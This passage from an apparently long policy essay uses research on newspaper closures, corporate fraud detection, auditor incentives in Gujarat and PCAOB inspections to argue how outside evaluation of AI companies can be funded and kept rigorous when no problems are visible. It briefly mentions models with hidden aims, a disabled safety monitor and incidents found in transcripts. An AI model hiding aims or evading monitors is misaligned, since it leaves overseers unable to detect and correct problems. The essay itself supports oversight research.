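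The records include only violations that an agency detected, so they may understate the damage. For example, if violations rose by 20% after a newspaper closed, from 100 to 120, but the share that agencies detected fell from 50% to 45% because reporters no longer alerted them, recorded violations would rise by only 8%, from 50 to 54. Federal workplace-safety inspectors did not visit significantly more often after closures, so more frequent inspections probably don't explain the increase in recorded violations. But those inspectors also didn't step in to replace the reporters.

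Data on toxic pollution can show changes in company behavior even when nobody is caught breaking the law. At 862 facilities that report their toxic releases to the federal government, releases rose by 18.3% after a local newspaper closed. These releases aren't necessarily illegal, but the newspaper might have covered them. If companies also became less honest in their reports, the real increase was larger.

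Local newspapers were imperfect watchdogs because they earned roughly 60% of their revenue from advertising and, according to earlier studies that Heese and colleagues cite, favored local companies in their coverage. So even investigators who depend partly on the companies they investigate, as many AI evaluators do, may deter some misconduct.

### Borrowing costs after a newspaper closes

Lenders seem to expect local governments to behave worse without a newspaper. In *Financing dies in darkness?*, Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) compared the interest that local governments paid on new bonds before and after 204 newspaper closures between 1996 and 2015. The closures included newspapers that stopped publishing daily as well as those that disappeared. Starting three years after a closure, governments paid an extra 5.5 basis points, or 0.055 percentage points.

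Even an extra 5.5 basis points adds up because local governments borrow a lot. The average bond issue was about $65 million, with an effective life of around ten years, so the increase would cost taxpayers nearly $360,000 per issue. Gao and colleagues give a figure of $650,000, which assumes the ten-basis-point increase they found for bonds that depend on the revenue of a particular project, where officials may find it easier to misuse money.

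Declining local economies don't explain the result well. Borrowing costs rose by 7.3 basis points in counties that lost a newspaper, compared with neighboring counties of similar population that kept theirs. The increase was 10.3 basis points in counties that had few newspapers before the closure, but closures had no significant effect in counties that had many. Insured bonds, on which an insurer pays if the government can't, showed no significant change. This suggests lenders worried about how well the government would manage its money.

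Some changes in government were consistent with that worry. After a closure, governments became more likely to refinance bonds early in ways that usually lose money. Counties also employed about four more government workers per 1,000 residents, collected about $85 more tax per person and ran deficits about $53 larger per person. Gao and colleagues interpret the increases in staffing, taxes and deficits as inefficiency. But some residents may have wanted more public services, so higher taxes and staffing are weaker evidence of misconduct than higher borrowing costs or worse financial deals.

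Newspapers that later closed had published about 150 articles a year on local government budgets, but only about 80 in their final year. Their football coverage shrank by a similar proportion, so editors apparently cut back because they were running out of money rather than because there was little government misconduct to report.

The internet didn't replace the lost reporting. Newspaper closures raised borrowing costs about as much in states with high internet use as in those with low use. At least until 2015, online outlets mainly spread existing news and did little original reporting on local government. In the share market, by contrast, hedge funds quickly took over some of the brokers' work because they could profit from it.

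Bell, a small city near Los Angeles, is an extreme example. Its local newspaper closed in the late 1990s. By 2010, the town manager was earning $787,637 a year, up from $72,000 in 1993, in a city where the median household earned about $30,000. Residents had tried for years to attract the media's attention before reporters from the Los Angeles Times investigated. Prosecutors then charged eight officials, alleging that they had stolen $5.5 million.

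### Fraud when investors are optimistic

Newspaper closures show what happens when watchers disappear, but not whether good times make the remaining watchers less watchful. Wang, Winton and Yu (2010), in *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions*, come closer to answering that question. They compared fraud at American companies going public with how optimistic investors were about each company's industry. Fraud was more common when investors were more optimistic, but less common when they were extremely optimistic.

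Povel and colleagues' model predicts this pattern. Carlson School of Management's *The Relationship Between Corporate Fraud and Investor Optimism* (2013) gives examples from the sample, which covered 1995 to 2005. Many companies went public in the late 1990s without revenue, and Winton explained that they had no need to falsify their accounts because investors would buy the shares anyway. Telecom investors were optimistic but still wanted to see financial reports, and regulators found fraud at several large telecom companies.

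Wang and colleagues found evidence that how closely investors monitored companies changed with investors' optimism, and so did how much executives stood to gain in the short term. If executives could make more money from a high share price during a boom, fraud might have risen even if investors had watched as closely as ever.

It also mattered who the watchers were. An earlier version of the paper, covering 1995 to 2002, found that companies with venture capital investors were less likely to commit fraud when investors were pessimistic but more likely to when investors were optimistic. Venture capitalists usually know a company well and can question its managers, but they also profit if the company sells its shares at a high price. Good access to a company is therefore not enough if the people who have it would rather not find problems.

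The study could count only fraud that somebody uncovered. A crash often exposes fraud from the preceding boom, so the count could overstate how common fraud is in booms relative to other periods. Wang nevertheless concluded that "the time to be looking for fraud is during boom times". According to the Carlson School, the study led economists at the SEC to review how and when the agency uses its resources. Investors who expect to find no fraud have no reason to look for it, but a regulator with a fixed budget can decide to search harder when investors relax.

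### What extra scrutiny found after Arthur Andersen collapsed

Researchers who study misconduct usually see only the cases that come to light. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, to estimate how many stay hidden. Andersen had audited Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the accounts carefully. Journalists and traders who bet on falling share prices also searched these companies for similar fraud.

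Dyck and colleagues compared 353 large companies that Andersen had audited in 2001 with 2,404 that had used other auditors. They counted misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The companies couldn't have known about the extra scrutiny when they began the misconduct, so deterrence shouldn't explain any difference in how much came to light.

Suppose both groups committed fraud equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's former clients. Then

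detection rate in normal times = share of other companies caught / share of Andersen's former clients caught

If, for example, investigators caught 3% of the other companies and 9% of Andersen's former clients, the normal detection rate would be one third. The actual estimates depend on the type of misconduct:

| Type of misconduct | Cases at large companies | Normal detection rate, large companies | Normal detection rate, small companies | Same ratio for large companies, 2004–2006 |
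|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud revealed through an auditor | 21 | 29% | No data | No data |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% | 42% | 112% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 63 | 47% | 29% | 63% |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 59 | 52% | 64% | 98% |

The best overall estimate is that 33% of frauds came to light, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. It combines the first two rows because they cover the problems auditors look for, and auditors were the people most likely to have looked harder. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that by 0.33 suggests that about 10% were committing securities fraud, whether or not it was discovered. These are alleged frauds, since companies normally settled before a court reached a verdict.

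Dyck and colleagues also estimated the cost of fraud, assuming that it destroys 25% of a company's share value if somebody detects it and 11% if nobody does. With a third of cases detected, the average loss is about 16%. If a tenth of companies commit fraud, the yearly loss is 1.6% of the value of all listed American companies, which came to $830 billion in 2021. This figure depends on estimates from several other studies, so it is less reliable than the detection rate.

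The estimated detection rate assumes that Andersen's clients were as honest as other companies. If they had committed fraud 1.5 times as often, the true rate would be 50%, not 33%. Dyck and colleagues checked eight indicators of fraud for 1998 to 2000 and found no significant sign that Andersen's clients were worse. Somewhat more of them had corrected their accounts (16.4%, against 13.7% of other companies), but the difference could be due to chance. If it reflected a real difference in fraud, the second row's estimate would rise from 34% to about 40%.

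Other errors would make the true detection rate lower. If the extra scrutiny exposed only 80% of the fraud at Andersen's former clients, the rate would be 33% × 0.8, or about 26%. The Enron scandal probably also led people to look harder than usual at the comparison group, the companies that had never used Andersen.

The last column of the table covers 2004 to 2006, when the special attention to Andersen's former clients had probably faded. None of the ratios in that column was statistically distinguishable from 100%, although the one for lawsuits is imprecise. If these companies had simply been less honest than others, investigators should have kept finding more misconduct at them. The extra cases found earlier also don't seem to be ones that would have come to light a little later anyway, because Andersen's former clients would then have had unusually few cases in 2004 to 2006.

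So two thirds of the misconduct stayed hidden at large companies that had compulsory audits, a national regulator and investors who could profit from exposing it. If AI investigators also detected only a third of problems, 30 clean reviews would be consistent with a problem rate of up to about 29%. Problems with AI models may be easier to find than false accounts because anyone can test a public model, or harder to find because most of a company's internal records are private. The Andersen estimate doesn't show which is true, but it is a reason not to assume a detection rate near 100% without evidence.

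*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (2009), an earlier paper by the same three economists, examined all reported fraud cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, the media and industry regulators discovered many of the frauds, while investors, auditors and the SEC were not the main discoverers. People were more likely to expose fraud if they had access to information or could earn money by doing so. The chance to improve their reputation generally made little difference, except for journalists in large cases.

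This evidence supports both the argument from incentives and the argument from access. It offers less support for the idea that AI evaluators will keep searching because a discovery would make them famous. Journalists might still want a scandal at OpenAI, but a technical flaw in a less famous company's model would bring them much less attention.

### Why AI evaluators are more like newspapers than traders

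A trader who discovers something can profit before anyone else knows it, without having to persuade the public, and the profit grows with the money the trader is willing to risk. The hedge funds that replaced brokers' analysts had this advantage. An AI evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw usually has nothing to trade, and in the earlier example received only 5% of the benefit to the public. Stable prices after a fall in research are therefore weak evidence that scrutiny of AI companies would recover on its own.

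Newspapers are more like nonprofit evaluators. Readers and advertisers paid for the whole newspaper, not for each discovery, much as donors pay for METR's staff whether or not they find anything. A safer factory or a more honest town council also helped people who never bought a copy. When the money disappeared for unrelated reasons, neither the internet nor federal workplace-safety inspectors made up for the loss, and conduct seems to have worsened.

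The newspaper studies can't show that a lack of scandals causes scrutiny to decline, because the newspapers shrank from losing advertising rather than from having too little to report. The studies support only the later claim that companies and governments behave worse once scrutiny has gone. The study of companies going public comes closest to linking good times, weaker monitoring and misconduct, but the people who relaxed their monitoring were investors, who, unlike nonprofit evaluators, were deciding what to buy.

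A newspaper's closure is also easier to notice than a gradual decline. Local factory managers know when the paper closes, but an AI company may not notice that an evaluator has started running fewer tests, and might keep behaving as if the risk of discovery were unchanged. Heese and colleagues found a smaller effect when they included newspapers that merged, became weekly or moved online. A partial loss of AI scrutiny might likewise do less damage than a complete one, at least until companies noticed.

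The effects of newspaper closures were modest, but towns without a newspaper still had police, courts, federal inspectors and elections. AI companies face fewer routine inspections, so losing an outside investigator could matter more. But OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike a factory in a small county, get constant attention from the national press. The studies also mostly concern fairly ordinary misconduct, so we can learn little from them about how losing scrutiny would affect the risk of a rare catastrophe.

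Both newspaper studies found the most damage where few or no other newspapers remained. Scrutiny of an AI company therefore depends on how many evaluators can see the same part of it, not on how many exist in total. OpenAI's four assessors work on different subjects, so if one left, there could be nobody inside the company to examine that subject. If METR's six employees left Anthropic, Anthropic would be in much the same position as a company in a town that had lost its only newspaper.

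## What audit markets show about who should pay the examiner

A newspaper may close when its advertisers leave, but American law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited every year, even if they haven't had a scandal in decades. The number of audits therefore doesn't depend on how many problems auditors find. The law has less control over how hard auditors look. An auditor can visit every year and still miss or ignore most of what is wrong, and anyone who reads only the reports will see a clean record.

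### Why an auditor might go easy on a client

An arrangement in which the examined company chooses and pays its examiner is called auditee pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, knew of no audit market in which the examined company didn't hire the auditor directly. An auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the client, while one who writes a soft report suffers only if somebody later discovers what was wrong. An auditor who cares only about money will therefore go easy on the client when

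added chance of losing the client × value of the client > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose a client is worth $2 million in future profits to its auditor, and a harsh report makes the client 30 percentage points more likely to leave. Writing that report then costs the auditor $600,000 on average. If getting caught writing a falsely mild one would cost the auditor $5 million in fines and lost business, the auditor will be honest only when the chance of getting caught is above 12%.

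Competition for clients can raise that threshold. With several rivals ready to take over, an unhappy client might be 50 percentage points more likely to leave, and the threshold would rise to 20%. Competition could also reward honesty if investors trust some auditors more than others and companies pay extra to hire the trusted ones. But this works only if outsiders can tell a careful audit from a careless one.

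### Credit ratings in good times

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* (2013), Heski Bar-Isaac and Joel Shapiro modeled an agency that decides how much to spend on accuracy. Investors can't see this spending, and they discover carelessness only when a bond with a good rating defaults. The agency then loses their trust and some of its future fees.

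The model predicts less accurate ratings in booms. Few borrowers default in a boom, so careless ratings are seldom exposed. Other employers also compete for skilled analysts, which makes accurate ratings more expensive to produce. And when fees are unusually high, the agency has more to gain from today's business than from protecting its reputation for years when fees are lower. This last effect weakens if the agency expects the boom to continue, because its reputation is then worth more.

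The auditor in the example would behave similarly. Suppose the chance of exposure is 15% in a recession and 5% in a boom. With a threshold of 12%, the auditor is honest in the recession and goes easy on clients in the boom, even though the law requires the same number of audits in both.

In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied what happened when a third agency, Fitch, won a substantial share of an American market long dominated by Moody's and Standard & Poor's. As Fitch's share grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings matched bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting defaults. Fitch didn't expand at random, so other changes may have contributed, but the result is a reason not to assume that more examiners will produce better examinations.

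Neither paper isolates the effect of who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that comes closer by comparing ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Another study they cite found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side, so the agency evidently had people who could do better work.

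### The experiment in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Auditors visit each plant in three seasons, measure its pollution and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors, though the other rules looked strict: audit teams needed technical qualifications, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three consecutive years, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

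A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800, but plants reported paying an average of about 24,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At these prices, many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the audit system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.

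In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Near the end of that year, the researchers also ran surprise checks at some of the other plants, so that they could compare the two systems:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
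|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |
| Readings of airborne particles just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Readings of airborne particles just under the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported about a third as many violations as the repeat checks found, compared with about 86% under the reform. A regulator who believed the old reports would have thought most of the pollution problem was solved.

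The old reports also contained too few very low readings. Auditors who only wanted to protect dirty plants would have had no reason to make clean ones look worse. Most likely, some auditors invented a figure slightly below the limit because that was cheaper than taking measurements.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at plants in the reform, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting better auditors. Many auditors in Gujarat became much more accurate when their incentives changed. This is encouraging because earlier psychological work suggested that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

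### Whether honest reports reduced pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had the plants surveyed again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reform. Water pollution was an estimated 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, a drop of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 60 milligrams per liter at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment, which is twice the legal limit and about a third of those plants' average.

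This evidence is weaker than the evidence on false reports. The estimate for water has a wide margin of error, and a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the overall difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the overall reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

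The dirtiest plants seem to have cut their pollution most, probably because they had the most to fear from the regulator. Plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold faced closure warnings or the loss of their utilities over 70% of the time, compared with under 10% for plants that exceeded it by less than 50%. Accurate reports mattered because the regulator was willing to act on them, at least in the worst cases.

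Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They called these numbers "far from definitive" because they had incomplete data on what plants spent to reduce pollution and uncertain estimates of the harm pollution caused. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the repeat checks might start colluding with the auditors.

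### Which parts of the reform worked

Random assignment, central payment and repeat checks began together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. In the formula above, random assignment removes the client's power to dismiss the auditor, and repeat checks raise the chance of exposure. Central payment makes it harder for a plant to reward a favorable report, though the plant could still offer a bribe.

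Auditors' bonus for accuracy began a year later, which makes its effect easier to see. Reported pollution at plants in the reform had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, with no similar jump at other plants. Auditors had apparently still been understating pollution in the first year. But the researchers didn't randomize the bonus, so they had to assume that nothing else changed at the same time.

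Some tentative evidence also suggests that the repeat checks helped. Once surprise checks reached plants outside the reform, auditors who had recently been checked became more accurate there, even though the plants still chose and paid them.

Higher fees alone probably wouldn't have stopped false reports. The average payment rose by 21,000 rupees, but an auditor who had previously measured nothing would have had to spend about 26,000 rupees more on travel and laboratory work to do the job properly. Without checks, that auditor would have earned more by continuing to invent readings. The old system also limited auditors to three years per plant, a version of the rotation that some American reformers have wanted, but that hadn't prevented false reports.

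### What changed when inspectors checked the auditors

The United States tried a narrower reform after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that inspects the auditors of listed companies. Auditing firms had previously reviewed one another. The PCAOB inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the PCAOB's record gives some idea of what inspections can achieve without changing who pays.

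Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, measured how strongly share prices reacted when companies announced surprising profits, because investors should react more to figures they trust. The inspections started at different times for different auditors, so the researchers could compare companies whose auditors were already subject to inspection with those whose auditors weren't.

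For clients of the large auditors, the reaction became almost 20% stronger, so a surprise that had previously moved a share price by 5% would now move it by nearly 6%. Other parts of the 2002 law took effect around the same time and could also have increased trust. But the effect was even stronger at companies exempt from the rule on internal controls, one of the main other possible explanations, and Gipper and colleagues found a similar effect as inspections of small auditors began over a three-year period. Two of the three researchers had held positions at the PCAOB, which didn't fund the study.

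These results show that investors trusted the accounts more, not that the accounts were more accurate. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, studied the audits themselves. Some foreign governments don't let the PCAOB inspect local auditors, even those that audit companies listed in the United States. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits.

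The two groups of auditors had looked alike before the inspections began, which makes it less likely that Lamoreaux's results only reflect differences between countries. Together, the increase in warnings and the fall in suspicious profits suggest that auditors became more willing to displease their clients. The warnings alone would be weaker evidence, since a nervous auditor might issue unnecessary ones.

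Inspections may also make a bad auditor less attractive to hire. *The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting* found that when the PCAOB had criticized a small auditor, its clients sold new shares at larger discounts. This is a correlation, and the reason may be that weaker companies hire weaker auditors. But if investors react to the reports, a company that picks a lenient auditor raises less money when it sells shares, which gives auditors a reason to compete by doing careful work.

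Auditors can weaken inspections by predicting them. In April 2026, the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who used to work at one of the largest firms, said firms send "an army" to the clients most likely to be inspected (Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*). The inspected audits may then look better than the rest. In Gujarat, auditors knew one in five of their readings would be repeated, but not which ones, so they had a reason to be careful with every reading.

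### The PCAOB under pressure

The PCAOB was nearly abolished. Project 2025, a conservative plan for a second Trump administration, recommended eliminating it. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have done so, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC, which supervises the PCAOB, then replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. George Kramer, who was a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, describes these events in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026).

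The new board has been loosening some rules. In June 2026, it proposed no longer requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Two months later, it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). It also wants to base inspections more on each firm's own quality controls and less on individual audits (Starling Insights, *Modernizing US PCAOB Audit Inspections*, 2026).

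Not all of this means weaker oversight. Logothetis said that using firms' own risk assessments could allow the PCAOB to inspect more audits (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program*, 2026). He also plans to check as early as 2027 whether firms are following new quality rules (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board to Scrutinize Firms’ Uptake of Quality Safeguards*, 2026). The board would still have a sizeable budget of $350 million for 2027 if the SEC approves it (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026).

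The latest inspection results are harder to interpret. They give the share of inspected audits in which the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, which doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong. For the four largest firms, the share was 26% in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young it fell from 37% to 5% in two years.

Kramer calculates that continuing the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% or 17% in 2025, not 8%. The firms may have improved, but if the true rate was that high, roughly half of the expected findings were missing from the published reports. He suspects that the board, or possibly the SEC, removed findings that inspectors had proposed. A law firm had told its readers that there had "never been a better time" to challenge their inspection results. The PCAOB dated the four reports up to nine weeks apart,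 after dating all four on the same day the year before, which might mean that some firms had done so.

Kramer admits this is speculation, and outsiders can't check it because the inspection process is confidential. A change in which audits the PCAOB selected could also explain part of the drop. The public can't reliably tell whether the record is much cleaner because auditors improved or because inspectors became more lenient.

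### Whether success caused the cuts

The PCAOB looks at first like an example of scrutiny weakening because it worked. More than twenty years after Enron, Logothetis credits inspections with improving audits but argues that they have to change (PCAOB). He has also said that firms have a "natural incentive to do the right thing", because those that do poor work will go out of business.

But the timing doesn't fit well. Project 2025 appeared in 2023, when the PCAOB was finding serious deficiencies in about a quarter of the audits it inspected at the largest firms. The 8% rate can't have caused the cuts, because the PCAOB published it afterward. The improvement to 20% came out shortly before the attempt at abolition in 2025, but serious deficiencies in one audit in five are unlikely to have persuaded people to stop inspecting audits.

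Cost and politics explain the changes at the PCAOB better than the long absence of an Enron-sized scandal does. The board said it was revising the quality rules because they had "proven to be costlier than expected", according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that critics had complained for years about the PCAOB's high salaries. The administration was also cutting other agencies, some more deeply. The absence of a scandal may have made the cuts easier to defend, but there is little direct evidence that it did.

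The legal requirement survived all of this because abolishing the PCAOB needed an act of Congress, which its opponents couldn't get. The SEC could replace the board and cut the budget on its own. A law can guarantee that inspections continue while leaving officials a lot of freedom to decide how demanding those inspections are.

### What this means for AI audits

The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should continue even if AI companies have no visible incidents for years. Whether those audits find anything will depend on the auditors' incentives. LawAI warns that under the main American proposals for licensed AI verifiers, developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers, as the plants in Gujarat did with their auditors.

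The conflict of interest could be worse in AI than in accounting because there are so few clients. An accounting firm with 500 clients who pay equal fees risks 0.2% of its income by upsetting one of them, while an AI auditor with five such clients would risk 20%.

Paying auditors from a central pool would help, but it wouldn't remove the conflict if companies could still choose who gets access. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but it depends on the company for access much as an auditor depends on a client for fees. Giving an outside body the power to assign evaluators, with access guaranteed, might therefore matter more than changing who pays them. The Gujarat experiment can't settle this because it changed both who assigned the auditors and who paid them.

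Random checks on auditors address the decline in quiet times more directly. In the earlier example, the chance of exposure fell to 5% in good times because few failures came to light on their own. If a second team repeated one audit in five and caught 90% of soft reports, the chance of exposure would rise to about 22%, well above the 12% at which the auditor becomes honest. At $0.4 million per repeat, this would add $80,000 to the average cost of an audit. But if the second team caught only a third of soft reports, the chance would be about 11%, and the auditor would still write soft reports.

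That second figure is a serious concern for AI. The engineering colleges in Gujarat could measure the same pollutants at the same place with reliable instruments. A second team could rerun a test of whether a model can write working cyberattacks, provided the company hadn't changed the model since. The team couldn't easily verify a judgment that the model has no hidden aims, because researchers don't agree on how to test for them. If both teams used the same flawed test, paying auditors to match the second team would reward agreement rather than accuracy.

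Somebody also has to act on an honest report. Brundage and colleagues want a body like the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. That would put pressure on auditors, but in Gujarat the plants also had a regulator to fear. Most of the significant risks that outside evaluators have reported at AI companies have received no specific public response. More accurate audits won't change that unless a regulator, insurer or customer penalizes companies for ignoring the findings.

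## Ways to keep investigation going in quiet periods

Suppose AI companies improve until only 5% of cases hide a serious problem. A search that never misses would then earn the investigator in the earlier example $125,000 on average (5% of the $2.5 million reward), but it would still cost $400,000. The public would still want the search, because it prevents $2.5 million in harm on average. But the search probably won't happen unless somebody covers the $275,000 shortfall.

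A retainer, which is a fixed fee for doing the search whatever the result, would cover it. So would a larger reward for each finding, but an investigator who lived on rewards alone would need $8 million per finding to break even. The average cost to the funder is the same, since an extra $5.5 million in 5% of cases also comes to $275,000 per search. The difference appears as problems become rarer:

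| Base rate | Expected reward per search | Retainer needed | Reward needed without a retainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | $400,000 | None | $2.5 million |
| 5% | $125,000 | $275,000 | $8 million |
| 1% | $25,000 | $375,000 | $40 million |
| 0.8% | $20,000 | $380,000 | $50 million |

A retainer never has to exceed the cost of the search, so a funder can set it fairly accurately without knowing the base rate. If the funder assumes a base rate of 5% and the true rate is 1%, the retainer is $100,000 too low, while the reward is $32 million too low.

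But a retainer also pays investigators who don't search. An investigator who accepts $275,000 and does the work breaks even on average, while one who skips the work keeps the whole fee and can report no problems, which is what people expect to hear in a quiet period.

Other mechanisms change different parts of the calculation:

| Mechanism | What it changes | Does the money depend on incidents? |
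|---|---|---|
| Required audits | Pay for searching | No, as long as the law stands |
| Industry levy | Pay for searching | No, but it falls if the industry shrinks |
| Public institute | Pay for searching | Not directly, but legislators review the budget |
| Retainer | Pay for searching | Not until renewal |
| Bounty | Reward for finding | Yes |
| Whistleblower award | Reward for finding | Yes, because fines pay for it |
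| Legal protection for researchers | Cost of access | It needs almost no money |
| Near-miss reporting | Cost of access, and how much there is to find | No |
| Insurance with inspections | Who bears the loss | Partly, because insurers inspect less when they expect few claims |
| Seeded faults | Reward for finding, and detection rate | No |

### Paying for the search itself

In the inspection game, companies broke the rule in 16% of cases because the investigator was free to stop checking when they behaved well. A law that requires audits removes that freedom. Suppose again that breaking the rule is worth $1 million to a company and getting caught costs it $5 million. If every case has a 25% chance of an audit, breaking the rule costs the company $250,000 on average, so it complies. The auditors then find no violations year after year, and legislators may decide that the audits waste money,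 even though companies comply because of them.

The audits also have to be unpredictable. If auditors announce in advance which quarter of the cases they will examine, the company can comply in those and break the rule in the rest. Random audits cost the same $100,000 per case but deter the company in every case. If auditors miss half of all violations, they have to examine more than 40% of cases at random to have the same effect.

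Some of the best evidence for random inspections comes from California workplaces. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 workplaces that state safety inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar ones they had not picked. Injuries fell by about 9% after an inspection, with no detectable loss of jobs. In a 2007 study of village road projects in Indonesia, the economist Benjamin Olken found that raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% cut the share of spending that went missing by eight percentage points. Officials did the checking in both cases, so neither study shows that audits work when the company hires the auditor, and the factories in Gujarat are a reason to doubt that they do.

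Governments can also require audits of the AI companies they buy from. Brundage and colleagues want them to write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for health and defense. This needs no new regulator, but it affects only companies that want government contracts.

Under an industry levy, every company pays according to its size, and the money goes to a body that decides what to investigate. A levy of 0.1% on four companies that each spend $3.3 billion a year on AI development would raise about $13 million, enough for 48 retainers of $275,000. Companies would pay more during a boom, and the studies of corporate fraud suggest that investors are least watchful then. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers nearly all of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates.

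A regulator funded by a levy can still have its budget cut if another body has to approve it. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a fee on listed companies, but the SEC approves its budget and was able to cut it. The companies that pay a levy also have a reason to lobby for a smaller one, and their case is easier to make after several years without a scandal.

Public institutes pay salaries out of taxes, so their staff can keep testing models even in a year when they find nothing. Fears about layoffs at the US AI Safety Institute in early 2025 show that a change of government can threaten this work more quickly than a lack of incidents can. Legislators can approve several years of funding at once, but later legislators can reverse the decision.

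Donors could offer more protection by giving a lump sum. If the $71 million that METR's donors committed were invested as an endowment paying out 4% a year, it would cover about ten $275,000 retainers a year indefinitely, even if those donors lost interest in AI. But if the most dangerous years are close, spending the money now would do more good than saving it. An endowed evaluator also never has to convince anyone that its work is still useful, which makes it easier to keep running outdated tests.

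### Paying for results

Bounties pay only for flaws that people find, so nobody gets paid for pretending to search. But they have the problem in the table above. The payment has to rise as flaws get rarer, and data from HackerOne suggest that higher payments attract few extra reports. Bounties work best just after a company releases new software.

Unlike bounties, whistleblower awards pay insiders who already know about a problem and don't have to search for it, such as an engineer who has seen a disabled safety monitor. An outside investigator has to guess how likely a search is to succeed, and gives up when the base rate seems too low. Awards can therefore keep working after outsiders have stopped looking.

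The SEC runs the best-known American whistleblower reward program. When a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2011. These payouts are consistent with evidence that money encouraged people to expose corporate fraud.

Whistleblowers risk their careers, so their awards have to be large. An engineer who expects to lose $2 million in future pay and sees a one-in-four chance of an award needs it to be $8 million to break even. If the award is 20% of the company's fine, the fine would have to reach $40 million. If the company did something dangerous but legal, there would be no fine to share. Awards also don't help uncover problems that employees haven't noticed, such as the incidents that Anthropic discovered months later in its own transcripts.

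### Making problems cheaper to find

Legal protection helps researchers who would investigate if they didn't fear a lawsuit. If a search carries a 10% risk of a $500,000 legal bill, its expected cost rises from $400,000 to $450,000, and an investigator gives up when the base rate falls to 18% instead of 16%. In 2022, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

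Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbors, rules that would protect researchers and auditors from legal action if they follow established good practice. Without that condition, a careless test could cause damage for which nobody is responsible. Even a good safe harbor only removes a legal obstacle, and researchers and auditors would still need funding and access to companies' internal records.

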